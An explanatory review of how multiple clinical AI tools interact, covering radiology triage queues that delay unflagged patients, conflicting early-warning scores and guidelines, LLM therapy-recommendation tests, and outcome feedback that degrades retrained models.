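Load has the largest effect in these formulas. Flagging 15% of scans saves each flagged patient less than 5 minutes at 50% load and about 80 minutes at 90%. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, likewise found that a device helps most in a busy, short-staffed department. The delay for unflagged patients also grows with load, from less than one minute at 50% to 14 minutes at 90%.

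### The multi-QuCAD study

Researchers at the FDA built a program, QuCAD, that predicts how one device changes the wait for patients with one disease. In late 2025, Mastrianni and colleagues extended it to several devices and diseases as multi-QuCAD. Multi-QuCAD sends each simulated patient through two queues, one with the devices and one without, and compares the waits. In most runs, the simulated changes in waiting time were within 10% of those calculated with queueing formulas.

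The main example is a queue of brain scans, 30% with contrast dye and 70% plain. A blocked artery appears on 12.5% of the dye scans. Of the plain scans, 21% show a subdural bleed (under the brain's tough outer covering) and 5.3% show a subarachnoid bleed (in the fluid-filled space around the brain). One radiologist reads every scan, taking 30 minutes on average.

The researchers estimated the devices' accuracy by averaging figures from FDA clearance files. Twelve devices for blocked arteries had an average sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 91%. Twelve devices for brain bleeds averaged 94% and 93%. The researchers also used the brain-bleed averages for the subdural device because the files didn't separate the types of bleed.

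Hospitals have no standard way to combine several devices in one list, so the study compares two protocols. Under the priority protocol, all flagged scans go to the front and the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, whichever device flagged them. Under the hierarchical protocol, the hospital ranks the conditions by urgency, and scans flagged for the most urgent condition go first. The study ranks blocked arteries first, purely as an illustration.

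With these inputs, the formulas above give the following average waits at 80% load under the priority protocol, if the radiologist finishes the scan in hand:

| Patients with | No device (minutes) | Artery device only (minutes) | Artery and subdural devices (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked artery | 120 | 33 | 38 |
| A subdural bleed | 120 | 126 | 37 |
| A subarachnoid bleed | 120 | 126 | 139 |

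The simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues follow the same pattern. The artery device shortens the wait by 87 minutes for a patient with a blocked artery and lengthens it by 6 minutes for a patient with a subdural bleed. This queue has about four patients with subdural bleeds for every one with a blocked artery, so together those four wait about 23 minutes longer. Adding the subdural device then shortens the wait by almost an hour and a half for patients with subdural bleeds and lengthens it by about 6 minutes for patients with blocked arteries.

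No device flags subarachnoid bleeds in this example, and adding the second device more than triples the delay for patients who have them, from 6 minutes to more than 19. These patients are about as numerous as those with blocked arteries. Under the hierarchical protocol, patients with blocked arteries regain about 4 minutes and patients with subdural bleeds wait about 1 minute longer. The protocol barely changes the delay for patients with subarachnoid bleeds, since it mainly reorders the scans ahead of theirs.

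The researchers also simulated a radiologist who stops reading a scan as soon as a more urgent one arrives. At this load, interruptions increased both the savings and the delays by about 25%.

### Patients whom a study of the target conditions leaves out

The study includes one experiment without subarachnoid bleeds and one with them. In the first, the second device delays patients with blocked arteries by a few minutes but otherwise brings only benefits. A hospital that timed only its patients with blocked arteries and subdural bleeds would reach the same conclusion. It would correctly find that waits had fallen by more than 80 minutes in both groups, but it would miss the delay to patients with subarachnoid bleeds.

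The FDA's rules for triage software, reproduced on the device-records site Innolitics, give faster review of prioritized images as an example of what a maker's testing might show. A maker can pass such a test without measuring how long the other images wait for review.

In practice, a hospital can buy a device that checks head scans for subarachnoid bleeds. One in the FDA's records, from the company Annalise, checks for both subdural and subarachnoid bleeds. The uncovered group in the simulation represents the urgent conditions that a hospital's devices don't check for, and every hospital will have some.

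### False alarms that help the wrong patients

A device's mistakes can shorten the wait of patients it was not built for. The subdural device examines every plain head scan, and when it wrongly flags one that shows a subarachnoid bleed, that patient moves to the front. If the devices flag a share *f* of some group of patients, the group's average wait is the wait with no devices multiplied by

(1 − *ρf*) / (1 − *ρP*).

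The group's wait therefore gets shorter if the devices flag its scans more often than the average scan on the list, and longer if they flag them less often. Whether the flags are correct doesn't affect the wait.

In the table above, the devices flag 23% of all scans but only about 7% of those with subarachnoid bleeds, and the flags on that 7% are all mistakes. To stop these patients from losing time, the hospital would have to lower the subdural device's threshold until it wrongly flagged about 46% of the plain scans without a subdural bleed. Patients with blocked arteries would then wait about 49 minutes instead of 38. Mastrianni and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. In a larger example with four devices and nine invented conditions, patients with one condition that had no device waited slightly less because two error-prone devices examined the same scans.

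A hospital that replaces a device with a more specific one may therefore lengthen the wait for some urgent patients. Although this is a poor reason to keep an inaccurate device, the hospital has reason to check which patients' scans were being read sooner because of the old device's false positives.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

No hospital has confirmed the multi-QuCAD results. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that they could not get the data for a test, which would need to include the patient's condition for every scan on the list and the times when each scan arrived and when a radiologist opened and reported it.

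Some of the simplifications make the delays look large. The researchers modeled a single radiologist to estimate the greatest possible savings and delays. Waits are also proportional to reading time, so with 10-minute reads the subarachnoid delay would be about 6.5 minutes. The researchers assumed the split between dye and plain scans because they found no published figure.

The model also assumes that the devices' errors are independent. If their false alarms tend to fall on the same scans, unflagged patients are delayed less than the model predicts. The model does not account for one disease making another more likely, or for one patient having several scans.

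### What hospitals have measured

The single-device model has passed one test against hospital records. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 chest scans from an academic medical center, taken before and after the center installed a device for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

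| | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) | Saving (minutes) | QuCAD's prediction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (not significant) | 2.1 |

The match is good but depends partly on an estimate of how many radiologists were available, which the records did not show. The predictions in the table assume three. Staff said the number was usually three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no saving even in work hours.

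The same study suggests that a single device may barely delay other patients. Only about one in 300 of the scans these radiologists read came from patients with clots, because their list also included X-rays and other scans. At its stated accuracy, the device would have flagged about one scan in 200. The time saved for flagged patients would then delay each of the other scans by less than ten seconds on average. Delays are much longer in the brain-scan example because its devices flag almost a quarter of the list. A hospital can estimate its own risk from the combined share of the whole list that its devices flag.

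Other field studies of single devices disagree about the size of the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a hospital where the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a study in which reports on brain bleeds took 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it. Differences in load or in how a device presents its result could explain much of this. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* discusses a study by O'Neill and colleagues in which pop-up notices and flags had no effect on waiting times. Flagged scans had shorter waits than unflagged ones, 12.0 minutes against 15.5, only when the hospital moved them up the list. Critics cited by Health Imaging noted that the study covered one type of scan,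 while many reading lists mix several.

Comparing flagged with unflagged scans also overstates the benefit. In the simple queue above, with 15% of scans flagged, the two groups' waits differ by 36 minutes, but flagged patients wait only 31 minutes less than they would without the device. The other 5 minutes are the delay the device adds for unflagged patients. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) compared 8,723 head scans this way, 21% of them flagged by a bleed detector. Flagged outpatient scans waited 70 minutes on average and unflagged ones 674. In emergency cases, which radiologists already read quickly, the waits were 72 and 85 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Without figures from before the device was introduced, we can't tell how much of the outpatient gap came from unflagged scans waiting longer than they used to.

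Ginat's study and the one on lung clots both come from the University of Chicago, and their periods overlap, so two triage devices were apparently running there at once. Each study timed scans for only one of them. *How AI Reduced Length of Stay Across Service Lines*, from the software company Aidoc, reports on Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, which has detectors for both brain bleeds and lung clots. Hospital stays became 11.9% shorter for patients with brain bleeds and 26.3% shorter for those with lung clots. Aidoc lists no results for other patients. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured the possible delay to patients whom triage devices move down the queue.

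Radiologists follow the new order when they can see it. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow*, studied a Korean hospital that added bleed scores to its reading list. The correlation between the order in which scans arrived and the order in which radiologists read them fell from 0.61 to 0.01. Reports became faster for scans both with and without bleeds. Reordering alone can't speed up both, so something else must have changed. One possibility is workload, since the study included 541 scans from the 35 days before the change and 415 from the 35 days after.

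### Ranking many conditions in one list

If devices cover every urgent condition, the delay should fall mainly on patients with nothing urgent. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated such a queue with data from a Hamburg hospital. The AI looked for eight findings and ranked the X-rays by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) first. The times below run from the X-ray to the finished report.

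| | Order of arrival (minutes) | Ranked by AI (minutes) | Ranked, with a limit on waiting (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, average | 80 | 36 | 39 |
| Pneumothorax, longest | 890 | 1,178 | 979 |
| Normal X-ray, average | 80 | 114 | 114 |
| Normal X-ray, longest | 940 | 2,093 | 1,412 |

On average, X-rays showing a collapsed lung were read 44 minutes sooner, but the AI missed 18% of them, and a missed case could end up among the normal X-rays at the back of the queue. Making the AI sensitive enough to miss only 5% produced more false alarms, which crowded the front of the queue and raised the longest wait to 1,293 minutes. Moving any X-ray that had waited beyond a set limit to the front worked better. This shortened the longest waits and added about 3 minutes to the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung. The same rule could protect patients whose condition no device detects.

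Everyone can gain if the AI also makes reading faster. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested a system in Singapore that sorted 1,054 chest X-rays into four levels of urgency and drafted the reports. The median time to report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. Average turnaround fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. The researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, so these figures aren't the waits that patients experienced, but they show why models that assume a fixed reading time can overestimate delays.

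Models that assume a fixed reading time can also underestimate waits. In the 40-minute queue, cutting the average read from 10 minutes to 8 would lower the average wait to 14 minutes. Lengthening the average read to 11 minutes, perhaps because the radiologist has to check several devices' findings, would raise the average wait to 81 minutes.

Hospitals and device makers are moving toward flagging more findings in each reading queue. University Hospitals in Ohio is installing a platform with 17 cleared algorithms across 13 hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *UH Scales AI Deployment to Quickly Spot Serious Conditions*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Radiology Triage* offers a bundle for 12 conditions. Some single products also now cover many conditions. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025) describes one that flags seven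 urgent findings on abdominal scans and moves those scans to the top of the list. In a January letter, the FDA (2026) cleared an Aidoc product for body scans. The product combines 11 new findings with 3 cleared earlier, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026).

A combined product lets its maker test all the findings together. The Innolitics record of the Aidoc file describes a test of sensitivity and specificity for each of the 11 new findings, on 1,769 stored scans. To predict waiting times, a hospital also needs to know how often false alarms for different findings fall on the same scan. With 14 findings, each with a specificity of 95%, and nearly all patients healthy, an unflagged scan in the simple queue would wait 42 minutes if the false alarms all fell on the same scans and 91 minutes if no two fell on the same scan.

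## Decision support that gives conflicting advice

Two triage devices can delay each other's patients without ever disagreeing. Clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient, can also conflict in what it tells them. Such conflicts need different remedies depending on their kind:

| | Example | Can both models be right? | What would settle it |
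|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate advice | Two sepsis models both tell a nurse to call the doctor | Yes | Removing or merging one of them |
| Disagreement about a fact | One score rates a patient as deteriorating, another as stable | Not if they predict the same event over the same period | Finding out which is more accurate |
| Incompatible treatments | One model advises fluids for sepsis, another advises limiting fluids for kidney failure | Yes | Weighing one condition against the other |

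Some models only appear to disagree. A score that predicts risk over the next 6 hours can rate a patient as safe while a score that covers the next 24 hours raises an alert, and both can be right. When two models recommend incompatible treatments, the conflict can arise without either model being wrong, so making them more accurate doesn't help.

Duplicate advice mostly takes up staff attention, though staff may also act on it twice. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a device that largely duplicated what a hospital already had. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. The hospital stopped using it after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said nurses noticed trouble in the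 sickest patients much sooner than the device did.

### Six early-warning scores at Yale

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on factual disagreement. It compared six early-warning scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health hospitals, and ranked the Epic Deterioration Index among the least accurate. Three of the scores were AI models (the Epic index, the Rothman Index and eCART). The other three (MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2) add up points for abnormal vital signs. In 16,693 stays (4.6%), the patient deteriorated, meaning they died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care.

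For a fair comparison, the researchers chose a "moderate-risk" threshold for each score that gave it about the same sensitivity for individual readings as a NEWS of 5. Over whole stays, the results were:

| Score | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Rothman Index | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| NEWS2 | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 33.5% | 82.0% |
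| MEWS | 36.3% | 82.6% |

Edelson and Churpek have a financial interest in eCART, which won the comparison. The comparison may also have put the Epic and Rothman scores at a disadvantage. Clinicians could see those two scores during care, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. If a visible score led staff to prevent a deterioration, the study would have counted a useful alert as a false alarm. However, the results were similar at hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and at those that didn't.

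Yale's hospitals were therefore running two AI scores for the same purpose on the same patients. Edelson and colleagues did not report how often the two disagreed, but the range can be calculated from their totals. At the moderate threshold, the Epic index flagged 121,471 stays and the Rothman Index flagged 76,287, so the Epic index must have flagged at least 45,184 stays (12% of all stays) that the Rothman Index did not. At most, the two disagreed on about half of all stays. The totals also imply that between 2% and 10% of the patients whom only the Epic index flagged went on to deteriorate. These limits apply to the researchers' thresholds, and the hospitals may have used others.

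Different thresholds alone can produce a lot of disagreement. The Epic index flagged an additional 23% of all stays at the moderate threshold compared with the study's "high-risk" threshold. Two wards using the same software with different thresholds could therefore treat nearly a quarter of patients differently.

Scores can also disagree for a few hours and then agree. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time before a deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index. The Epic figure is low largely because the index missed 46% of cases at that threshold, and the researchers counted each missed case as zero hours.

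A ward that runs several scores could avoid most factual disagreements by acting on the most accurate one and hiding the rest. The study gives good reason to do this, but it doesn't show whether some pair of scores would work better than the best one alone. That depends on whether the second score catches patients the first misses.

No published study seems to have recorded what staff do when two scores disagree about a patient. Hospital policy may leave them little choice. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Bedside staff still had to evaluate every one, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions. Where staff must answer every alert,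 they have to evaluate the patient even if a second score rates that patient as stable.

### When disagreement helps

Disagreement can also be useful because it tells a clinician to look again. The two invented sepsis models from the discussion of joint errors show how much a second model can add. If one model flags a patient, the chance of sepsis is 30%. The second model's result changes that figure (the table again assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors):

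| | Patients out of 1,000 | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flag the patient | 88 | 41% |
| Only one does | 94 | 9% |
| Neither does | 818 | 0.7% |

When the models disagree, the alert is probably false, but the patient is still almost twice as likely as average to have sepsis, so a quick second look would be sensible. The 9% figure would be the same at any correlation below 1, provided the correlation is equal among patients with and without sepsis. A higher correlation makes disagreements rarer, but it reduces the true and false alerts among them by the same proportion.

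Staff can benefit from a disagreement between models only if they know about it. A score below its threshold usually produces no alert, so a nurse may see one model's alert and not realize that a second model has assessed the patient. Staff also need the time to look again and the authority to act on what they find. Edelson and colleagues cite a randomized study in which clinicians were likely to follow an AI model even when it was biased, so looking again may not always correct a mistaken first judgment.

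Checking again can settle a disagreement about a fact, but it helps less when the recommended treatments are incompatible, because both recommendations may still be correct.

### Twelve medicines for one patient

Doctors faced the problem of incompatible treatments long before AI, in clinical practice guidelines. Medical bodies write these guidelines to recommend how to treat a disease, and most cover one disease at a time. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed all the relevant guidelines for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She had high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways.

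The researchers made the plan as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed. It still came to 12 medicines, with 19 doses a day at five different times, plus a weekly tablet after which she had to sit upright for half an hour. She also had 14 non-drug tasks, such as checking her feet and doing several kinds of exercise. Without insurance, the medicines would have cost $406 a month.

Several of the treatments worked against each other:

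| Treatment | Prescribed for | Possible effect on her other treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrochlorothiazide | High blood pressure | Raises blood sugar and may weaken a diabetes drug |
| Naproxen | Osteoarthritis | Raises blood pressure, weakens hydrochlorothiazide and adds to the bleeding risk from aspirin |
| Aspirin | Diabetes | May weaken a blood pressure drug |
| Calcium | Osteoporosis | May weaken aspirin and reduce the level of another osteoporosis drug |

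Advice about exercise could also conflict. If diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet, the osteoporosis guideline would still recommend weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline cautioned that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

These are possible conflicts in an invented patient, and some are minor. The researchers note that hydrochlorothiazide's effect on blood sugar is probably small, and patients can manage some of the other conflicts by taking the medicines at different times. A good doctor would also leave something out, but the guidelines gave little help in deciding what. Of the nine that Boyd and colleagues reviewed, seven made recommendations for patients with one additional disease and only four gave general guidance for patients with several. None discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan.

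Boyd and colleagues were particularly worried about schemes that pay doctors for following each disease's standards, because a doctor who sensibly dropped one treatment could lose money. A hospital that judged each alert by how often clinicians accepted it would create a similar incentive.

Guideline writers have since paid more attention to the problem but have not solved it. Scherer and Burgers, in *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, look back on ten years of work by an international group on patients with several conditions and conclude that single-disease guidelines still contribute to excessive treatment. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* examined 2,500 recommendations from 18 guidelines. More than half lacked data on patient demographics, health outcomes or both, which makes it harder for a doctor or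 programmer to judge which patients they suit.

### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

An alert can turn the standard treatment for one condition into an order. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described an example to Scientific American. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The protocol called for intravenous fluids.

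Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. The incident shows that an accurate alert could still lead to the wrong treatment, and that staff may feel pressure to follow the protocol even when one of them sees a reason not to.

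It is weak evidence for anything more. The hospital would not comment on the case, and the published accounts rest on what Hart said. An earlier account, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor stepped in, but it doesn't mention dopamine. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page lists the event under February 17, 2026, although Scientific American places it a few years earlier. One case can't show how often such conflicts occur, and nobody can know whether the full dose would have harmed this patient.

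The case also involved only one model, and the conflict was between the sepsis protocol and what a nurse saw at the bedside. A second model that tracked kidney failure would have helped only if its output had reached the staff in time, or if other software had compared it with the protocol.

### How software merges guidelines

Software can make such comparisons once people have translated the guidelines into a form that a computer can process. Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, describe a system of this kind, built into the record software of a Serbian hospital. One of their examples is a 65-year-old man with mild COPD and heart disease. The system works as follows:

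1. Clinicians and engineers write each recommendation as an action, the thing it affects and the expected change. A beta-agonist inhaler, for example, keeps mild narrowing of the airways from getting worse. So does a different type, a muscarinic antagonist. A separate entry warns that beta-agonists can raise the risk of abnormal heart rhythms in people with heart disease.
2. The software reads the patient's details and selects the recommendations that apply. This man's age also brings in a vaccine against pneumonia.
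3. It looks for contradictions and alternatives. The recommendation for a beta-agonist contradicts the heart warning. The two inhalers do the same job, so they are alternatives.
4. It assembles sets of recommendations that contain no contradiction. One set has the muscarinic antagonist, the heart warning and the vaccine. Another has the beta-agonist and the vaccine, but leaves out the heart warning.
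5. It presents the sets to the doctor as possible care plans, with reasons, and the doctor chooses.

The fourth step shows that a plan without contradictions can still be a bad one. To choose the first set, the software needs a ranking of goals, such as one that puts heart safety ahead of the doctor's first choice of inhaler. The method can use such rankings, but the hospital's version left them out to keep the screen simple.

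Five lung specialists tried the system on 20 simulated patients each. They found at least one of the proposed plans suitable in 72% of the 99 recorded cases, and in another 27% after removing a pair of mistranslated recommendations. Support for the system may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the doctors also picked the plan at the top of the screen in 72% of cases, although the plans were in no particular order. In the example of the man with heart disease, the top plan was the beta-agonist that the doctor had already selected, and the explanation of the conflict came with another plan. All the recommendations came from a single COPD guideline, so the trial did not test conflicts between guidelines.

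A system called GoCom has had a more relevant test. The system, presented in *Towards a goal-oriented methodology for clinical-guideline-based management recommendations* (Kogan, Peleg and Tu, 2020), compares guidelines for different diseases and detects two types of conflict. In one, one guideline recommends starting a drug while another recommends stopping a drug of the same class. In the other, two treatments have opposite effects on the body, such as raising and lowering blood pressure.

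In the larger of two studies, 27 medical students and interns wrote treatment plans for complex cases with and without GoCom. With it, completeness rose from 31% to 78% and correctness from 68% to 83%. Experienced doctors might gain less, and the participants didn't treat real patients. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Comorbidity* describes another approach, which changes the guidelines to remove conflicts if physicians approve and leaves physicians to resolve any that remain.

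Few such systems have reached patients. Bochtler and Houta (2026), in *eHealth Approaches to Multimorbidity Management*, searched 1,660 records for digital tools that take account of how a patient's diseases affect each other, and found only seven projects. Few systematically tried to reconcile competing recommendations, and only two studies measured clinical outcomes, with mixed results. The search ended in May 2024 and excluded purely technical studies, so it probably missed some prototypes.

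Much of the difficulty is in the first step, because experienced clinicians have to help encode every guideline and keep it current. Hospital models pose a further problem because a risk score doesn't specify a treatment that software could check. For the patient in Nevada, someone would have had to encode both the sepsis protocol's instruction to give fluid and the need to limit fluid in dialysis patients.

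### Language models on patients with several conditions

Language models might avoid much of this labor because they can work from ordinary text. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in July 2025 on four cases that clinicians had prepared. Each model was tested in three setups. In the first, it answered directly. In the second, it listed the treatment goals and conflicts before answering. In the third, it played a general practitioner who could consult a team of simulated specialists. The specialists debated for up to five rounds, and if they still disagreed, a mediator proposed a compromise.

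Asking the models to list conflicts first clearly helped in one case. A woman taking the blood thinner warfarin had a urinary infection, and her antibiotic interacted with the warfarin. All four models left the interaction in place when they answered directly, but switched to an acceptable antibiotic when they had to list conflicts first. In a case involving kidney disease, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, all four direct answers introduced one or two drug interactions that the original prescription didn't have. Listing conflicts first prevented this for only two of the models.

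In a third case, a 76-year-old woman took aspirin to prevent a stroke, but it had given her an ulcer, and the drug protecting her from the ulcer was worsening her osteoporosis. The preferred answer was to replace aspirin with clopidogrel and stop the ulcer drug. Only Qwen2.5 proposed this, and only when it listed conflicts first or consulted the team. The answer key was debatable because current guidelines recommend continuing the ulcer drug, so the researchers also accepted answers that kept it.

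Overall, the team of specialists did no better than a single model working step by step. Most errors were omissions, which Wu and colleagues note are also the most common errors when clinicians manage such patients without decision support. Four cases are too few to rank the models, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

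An earlier version of the team is more relevant to hospitals that use a separate model for each disease. In it, each simulated specialist wrote its own treatment plan, and the system then merged the plans and looked for conflicts. The merged plans often contained unnecessary or redundant medicines, which increased the risk of conflicts. Wu and colleagues changed the design so that the general practitioner first identified the conflicts and then called in only the specialists needed to resolve them. They did not publish results for the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

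## Models that change the outcomes other models learn from

Two models can interfere with each other even if their advice never conflicts and different staff respond to it. When staff act on a prediction, they change what happens to the patient, and the changed outcome goes into the records later used to train or judge that model and others. This process is called outcome feedback.

Suppose 200 intensive care patients have a blood result that warns of kidney trouble (the numbers are invented). Under usual care, 60 of them, or 30%, would die, and a mortality model trained on past records predicts this rate. The hospital then installs a kidney model that alerts staff to the same warning sign. Staff stop drugs that harm the kidneys and adjust fluids, and 30 of the 200 die.

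| Situation | True risk of death | Mortality model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the kidney model | 30% | 30% |
| Kidney model in use | 15% | 30% |
| After retraining, if staff act on the kidney alert | 15% | 15% |
| After retraining, if the kidney alert is missing or ignored | 30% | 15% |

With the kidney model in use, the mortality model overstates these patients' risk twofold, although its software hasn't changed. A hospital that monitored each model separately would see the mortality model getting worse and might withdraw or retrain it, even though the decline happened because the kidney model is working.

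Retraining corrects the estimate only for patients who benefit from the kidney alert. A patient whose blood test comes late, or whose nurse dismisses the alert, still has a 30% risk. If the mortality model issues an alert when its estimate exceeds 20%, it would flag this patient before retraining but not after, so patients whom the kidney alert fails to help also lose the mortality alert.

The influence in this example passes through the patients and their records. Neither model takes the other's output as an input, so a list of each model's inputs would not reveal the influence.

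### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated how large such effects might become. They simulated the models' influence on real patients, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai system in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version appeared in the Annals of Internal Medicine as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023).

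When a model correctly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation sometimes changed the record to survival, as if staff had acted on the warning and saved the patient. The researchers tried versions in which 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of correct warnings prevented the outcome. They also simulated neglect, in which staff pay less attention to patients with reassuring scores. In the retraining scenario, 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe died as a result. For the main runs, the researchers set each model's threshold to catch 90% of cases.

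| Scenario | What the researchers simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Retraining a mortality model once, on records that its own use had altered | 9% to 39% loss of specificity |
| A new model | Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model had been in use | 8% to 15% loss of specificity |
| Two models at once | Acting on a kidney-injury model and a mortality model for the same patients | 1% to 28% loss of effective accuracy for each |

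These are relative losses. The largest loss in the retraining scenario was a fall in specificity from 44% to 27% on the Boston data, which would raise false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. It occurred when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. The area under the curve fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and performance leveled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

Much of the damage seems to come from something other than successful treatment. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% with no intervention, 48% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death and 41% when 50% did. The first 5% lowered specificity by 12 points, while the tenfold increase to 50% lowered it by only 7 more. The neglect assumption could explain part of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model flags 90 of them, and at the 5% rate staff save four or five. At a specificity of 44%,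 it leaves 396 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and neglect kills about four of those, about as many as staff save.

At that rate, the simulated model causes almost as many deaths as it prevents, and the new deaths occur among patients who seemed to be at low risk. To catch 90% of all deaths, the retrained model needs a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect, but the figures above include the effects of neglect.

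The new-model scenario is the closest to the kidney example. Mount Sinai's training records contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The kidney model changed 18 of those deaths to survivals at the 5% rate and 185 at the 50% rate. The specificity of the mortality model built afterwards dropped from 63% to 58% and 54%, respectively. Its area under the curve fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, so a hospital that checked only this measure could easily miss the problem. The new model also tended to overestimate risk, whereas the retrained model in the kidney example underestimates it. Staff therefore can't assume they know the direction of the error.

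Vaid and colleagues point out that these effects add up. Death can follow kidney injury, sepsis or pneumonia, so a model that helps prevent any of them alters the records of deaths. A mortality model can also alter the records of kidney injury, if closer monitoring of a patient with a high mortality score prevents one.

In the scenario with two models, both predict from the same snapshot of the patient, and staff act on the predictions in random order. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the simulation counts the other as invalid. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct.

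| | Staff act on 10% of correct warnings | Staff act on 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid kidney predictions, of 23,053 | 118 (0.5%) | 5,841 (25%) |
| Invalid mortality predictions, of 23,053 | 141 (0.6%) | 6,962 (30%) |

At the higher rate, effective accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for the kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the mortality model. These losses, about 25% and 28%, nearly match the shares of invalid predictions, so they come mostly from the counting rule. The simulation estimates how often one model's advice would overtake the other's, but it doesn't test whether the overtaken predictions were wrong. Extra fluids for the kidneys might leave a patient's risk of death almost unchanged. In this run, staff also acted on false alarms, and the simulation included a third, dummy model.

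At the higher rate, staff acted on 7.5 times as many warnings, and their actions invalidated about 50 times as many predictions. That is close to the square of 7.5, which we would expect if a prediction becomes invalid only when staff act on both models. A hospital could therefore see almost no conflict between its models when few staff follow them, but a good deal when most do.

The study covered only models that give yes-or-no answers from tables of intensive care data. Models that detect a condition the patient already has are less exposed to this problem, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. But they can still change the records other models learn from. If a triage device gets brain bleeds treated sooner, more patients with alarming scans survive, and a mortality model trained later associates such scans with a lower risk of death than patients would face without the device.

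### Whether repeated retraining settles down

In machine learning, this problem is known as performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues set out in 2020. Ordinary theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the deployed model, so theorists write it as *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's settings. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two goals. If *ℓ*(*z*;*θ*) is the model's error on a case *z*, the performative risk is

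PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*;*θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) equates a stable prediction with a fixed point, which is a prediction that comes true once people react to it.

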